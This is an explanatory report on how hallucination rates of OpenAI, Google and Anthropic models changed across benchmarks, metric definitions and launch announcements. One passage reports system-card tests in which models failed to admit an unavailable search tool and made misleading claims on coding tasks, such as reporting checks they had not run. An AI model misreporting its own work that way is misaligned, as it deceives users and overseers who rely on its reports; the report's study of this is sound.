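The low accuracies suggest that the models answered from memory, without web search. The share of wrong answers, which OpenAI called the hallucination rate, doubled from o1 to o3. But o3 also gave more right answers, because it attempted far more questions. The share of questions it answered rose by 29 percentage points, made up of 12 points of right answers and 17 points of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly. By that definition, the rate rose from 30% for o1 to 80% for o3.

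OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both correct and false, and that o4-mini knows less because it is smaller. It also said it needed more research to understand the result. Song, Shi and Zhao found that rewarding small models only for right answers can make them less likely to refuse to answer. The reinforcement learning used to train o3 may have had the same effect, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

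### The fall with GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI reported much lower figures for GPT-5. Its system card compares the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, with o3.

| Test | Web search | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts typical of ChatGPT use | on | Responses with a major factual error | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| SimpleQA | off | Error rate | 46% | 40% |
| SimpleQA | off | Accuracy | 54% | 55% |

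From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of responses with a major error fell by 78% on typical prompts with search, but the error rate on SimpleQA's short questions without search fell by only six percentage points. Search explains only part of the difference, because gpt-5-thinking also made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 in long answers written without search. A model can leave a doubtful claim out of a long answer and still be useful. Each SimpleQA question calls for a single fact, so the model can avoid an error only by knowing the answer or abstaining, and gpt-5-thinking abstained on about 5% of the questions.

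The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of SimpleQA and made about a third as many errors as o4-mini. OpenAI released both GPT-5 models together, yet their results were very different, so a low error rate for one model in a family is weak evidence about the others.

### GPT-4.5 against GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, can be compared with GPT-5 to get a rough sense of the effects of scale and post-training. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and put more of its effort into post-training. The table shows OpenAI's published results on SimpleQA without search. gpt-5-main is the version of GPT-5 that, like GPT-4.5, answers without a long chain of thought.

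| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |

GPT-4.5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than either version of GPT-5. This fits the evidence that factual recall depends mainly on size, since GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time. The GPT-5 models abstained somewhat more often, which lowered their hallucination rates by Artificial Analysis's definition to 87% and 89%, compared with 99% for GPT-4.5. Extra post-training did not make up for the facts GPT-5 had not stored, at least on this test.

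The comparison can't show how many errors a given amount of post-training removes. Epoch AI estimated the training compute because OpenAI does not publish it. The models also differ in data and probably in architecture, and the scores come from separate releases. OpenAI did not report GPT-4.5's results on the typical ChatGPT prompts where GPT-5 improved most, so GPT-5's post-training may have helped much more there than on SimpleQA.

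### Why OpenAI's later reports don't form a series

OpenAI continued to report fewer errors with later releases, but it changed the test. In December 2025 it tested GPT-5.2 on a set of ChatGPT queries with search on and reasoning at the highest setting. About 6.2% of the responses contained an error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1. Four months earlier, OpenAI had published a figure of 4.8% for GPT-5. The later figures are not comparable with that one and do not show that hallucination rose, because the prompts were different and so, probably, were the rules for counting an error.

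In March 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on prompts for which users had flagged factual errors. Compared with GPT-5.2, individual claims were 33% less likely to be false, but whole responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. The reduction for whole responses will usually be smaller if most responses contain several errors, because many will still have at least one after some are removed. For example, if each response makes 30 independent claims and 4% of claims are false, about 71% of responses contain an error. Cutting the false claims by a third lowers that share to 56%, a reduction of about 21%.

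### GPT-6 Astra and the conversations users had flagged

OpenAI used a similar test for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, removed identifying details, and had the new model respond. It reports two metrics:

- The response-level hallucination rate is the share of responses that contain any error.
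- The second metric is how often the model reproduces the specific error that the user had flagged.

A response that avoids the flagged error but makes a new one counts against the model only on the first metric. OpenAI warns that both rates should be much higher than in ordinary use, because every conversation in the set had already led a model into an error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were largest at the settings that allow the least time and reasoning. The older model may have had more room to improve there because it had little chance to check its first answer.

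This way of choosing conversations favours new models. Suppose an old and a new model are each wrong in 10% of conversations, but in different ones, and users flag the old model's failures. When OpenAI reruns those conversations, the old model might fail in 60% of them and the new one in 10%, so the new model would seem to fail one-sixth as often although the two are equally reliable. The bias is smaller in practice because real models share many errors. OpenAI recognises the same problem in its jailbreak tests, where it expects older models to score lower because the attacks were designed to defeat them. A random sample of recent conversations would give a fairer comparison.

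The description of the test also leaves out whether the models could search the web, which matters because search halved the failure rate of one leading model on the HalluHard test.

Two other tests in the system card concern false statements about the model's own work. In one, OpenAI gave models a task that normally requires a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to admit that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In the other, which used coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it had not run. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions against such behaviour that it includes in its own products, so those instructions can't explain the improvement.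 Users of either model in those products should see lower rates.

### The launch figures that changed

OpenAI also advertised a single hallucination rate for Astra on its launch page and changed it twice in little more than a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, traced the changes for *Fortune* through archived copies of the page. The first copies, from the afternoon of 3 September, listed 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from 5:20 that afternoon listed 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI had restored the original figures by the following evening.

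Astra's rate was lower than its predecessor's in both pairs of figures, at about a third of it in the first pair and about a fifth in the second. OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the software around it and the run. A variation of two points matters little for a rate near 50%, but it can halve a rate near 4% or raise it by half.

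Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" of hallucination and omits the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of a difference in scores might be due to chance. They also said that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions until the scores look better. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and its settings are still changing, but he wanted companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a number.

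According to a note on the launch page, the scores shown are the best achieved at any reasoning setting. Users who choose a faster setting may therefore see more errors than these scores indicate, even though Astra's advantage over the older model is largest at faster settings.

### How GPT-5.5 led on accuracy while guessing

AA-Omniscience gives all models the same questions, without search, so it avoids some of these problems. The table shows results for OpenAI's and Google's main models on the first version of the test. The last column is calculated from the other two.

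| Model | Released | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test when OpenAI released it, but it gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions it did not get right. The lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from that period were 17% and 22%, for two versions of xAI's Grok 4.20, and 25%, for MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

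Guessing can put a model ahead on accuracy because the metric doesn't penalize errors. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest, with one guess in seven right, scores 57% and gets 43% wrong. If it abstained instead of guessing, it would score 50% with no errors. By then GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3 Pro by only one point, so a small difference in how often the two models guessed could have decided which came first.

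Astra had higher accuracy and a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.5. If it had kept GPT-5.5's hallucination rate, its higher accuracy alone would have lowered the share of wrong answers from 37% to about 32%. The actual share was 19%, so most of the improvement came from guessing less. The French trade site LeMagIT also noted a significant drop in Astra's hallucinations, although the independent tests it reviewed found no major advance overall.

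### Google's change of direction

In 2025 Google's progress was almost entirely in accuracy. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that, in its own FACTS tests, Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered with a search tool and 35% fewer on questions answered from memory. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% to 72.1%. Gemini 3 Pro also took first place on AA-Omniscience, mainly because its accuracy was 14 points higher than that of the previous leader, Grok 4, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro still guessed on nearly every question it could not answer.

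Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Its accuracy hardly changed, and the number of wrong answers almost halved. A larger model would normally have recalled more facts too, so the improvement more likely came from a change in post-training.

Gemini 4 Argon, released in September 2026, went further, with a hallucination rate of 15% according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Its accuracy was five points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro and its share of wrong answers was about 15 points lower, so it lost about one right answer for every three errors it avoided. As a result, its overall score on the test was 42, almost the same as the 43 of OpenAI's Astra, which gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Training small models to abstain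 similarly reduces both errors and right answers.

### The latest results, and the figure for Gemini 4 Carbon

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. This lowered Argon's hallucination rate from 15% to 4%, but Astra's only from 51% to 50%. Scores from the two versions of the benchmark therefore can't be combined into a trend. The table shows results on the new version, 1.1, with calculated values marked "about".

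| Model | Reasoning setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | max | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | about 65% to 79% | 59% | about 12% to 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on accuracy, so its accuracy must lie between those of the two Claude models. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate is 59%, nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra's on the same version of the test. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%. OpenAI thus lost, within about two months, part of the improvement it had made on this measure between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The share of all questions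 answered wrongly may still have fallen if accuracy rose enough.

News reports disagree about Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate because they leave out its reasoning setting. Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) gives 4.2%, while other pages give 11.4%. Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard lists 4% at the medium setting, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 11% at the high setting. Both Artificial Analysis results are for version 1.1, so 4.2% and 11.4% very probably describe the same model at different settings.

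The lower figure leaves out every question Carbon got right, so Carbon is wrong about fewer than the 4.2% of factual questions that Voss suggests. If its accuracy at the medium setting is close to the 58% it reaches at the high setting, it answers fewer than 2% of all the questions wrongly.

More reasoning appears to make Carbon guess more, perhaps because a longer chain of thought produces more answers that seem plausible. Fable 5.2 does not show this pattern. Artificial Analysis reports accuracies of 77%, 78% and 79% for its three highest reasoning settings, with net scores of 64, 65 and 67, which imply hallucination rates of about 55% to 60% at all three.

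Whether Fable or Carbon is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. At its high setting, Carbon gives 21 points fewer right answers than Fable and about 7 points fewer wrong ones, so Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon would probably be safer for a doctor checking a dose from memory.

The leading companies have also changed places. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's positions to accuracy. A year later, Anthropic leads on accuracy, but its strongest models have hallucination rates of 50% or more. Google has the lowest rates among the three companies. In less than a year, its models went from guessing on nearly everything to abstaining on most of what they don't know. A company can evidently change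 how often its models guess without waiting for a much larger model.

### What the companies disclose

OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that its training aimed to make the models search the web effectively and hallucinate less when they rely on their own knowledge. It did not publish the rewards it used for abstaining or say how much each part of the training contributed.

OpenAI's accounts of later models are more general. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the training data for GPT-5.2 as a mixture of public web pages, material from partners, and contributions from users and human trainers. OpenAI attributes Astra as a whole to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The system card adds that OpenAI improved alignment at several stages, from choosing pretraining data to grading replies during reinforcement learning. Its section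 on hallucination gives the results of the user-flagged test but does not link them to any of these changes.

Meta described in unusual detail how it found facts that Llama 3 did not know and trained the model to refuse questions about them, but it did not establish how many errors this procedure prevented. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the procedure and test both versions under the same conditions. None of the results for commercial models above comes from such a comparison.

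A change in hallucination rate between two releases could come from more parameters, better data, rewards for abstaining, longer reasoning, or different instructions. Some of these have large effects even when the weights stay the same. Carbon's hallucination rate nearly triples between two reasoning settings, and GPT-5-mini's rose steeply when it was prompted to guess. OpenAI could easily rule out some explanations by publishing results for each new model with search on and off and at every reasoning setting. OpenAI also cautions that the scores it lists for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released, so an older model's score can change from one system card to the next.
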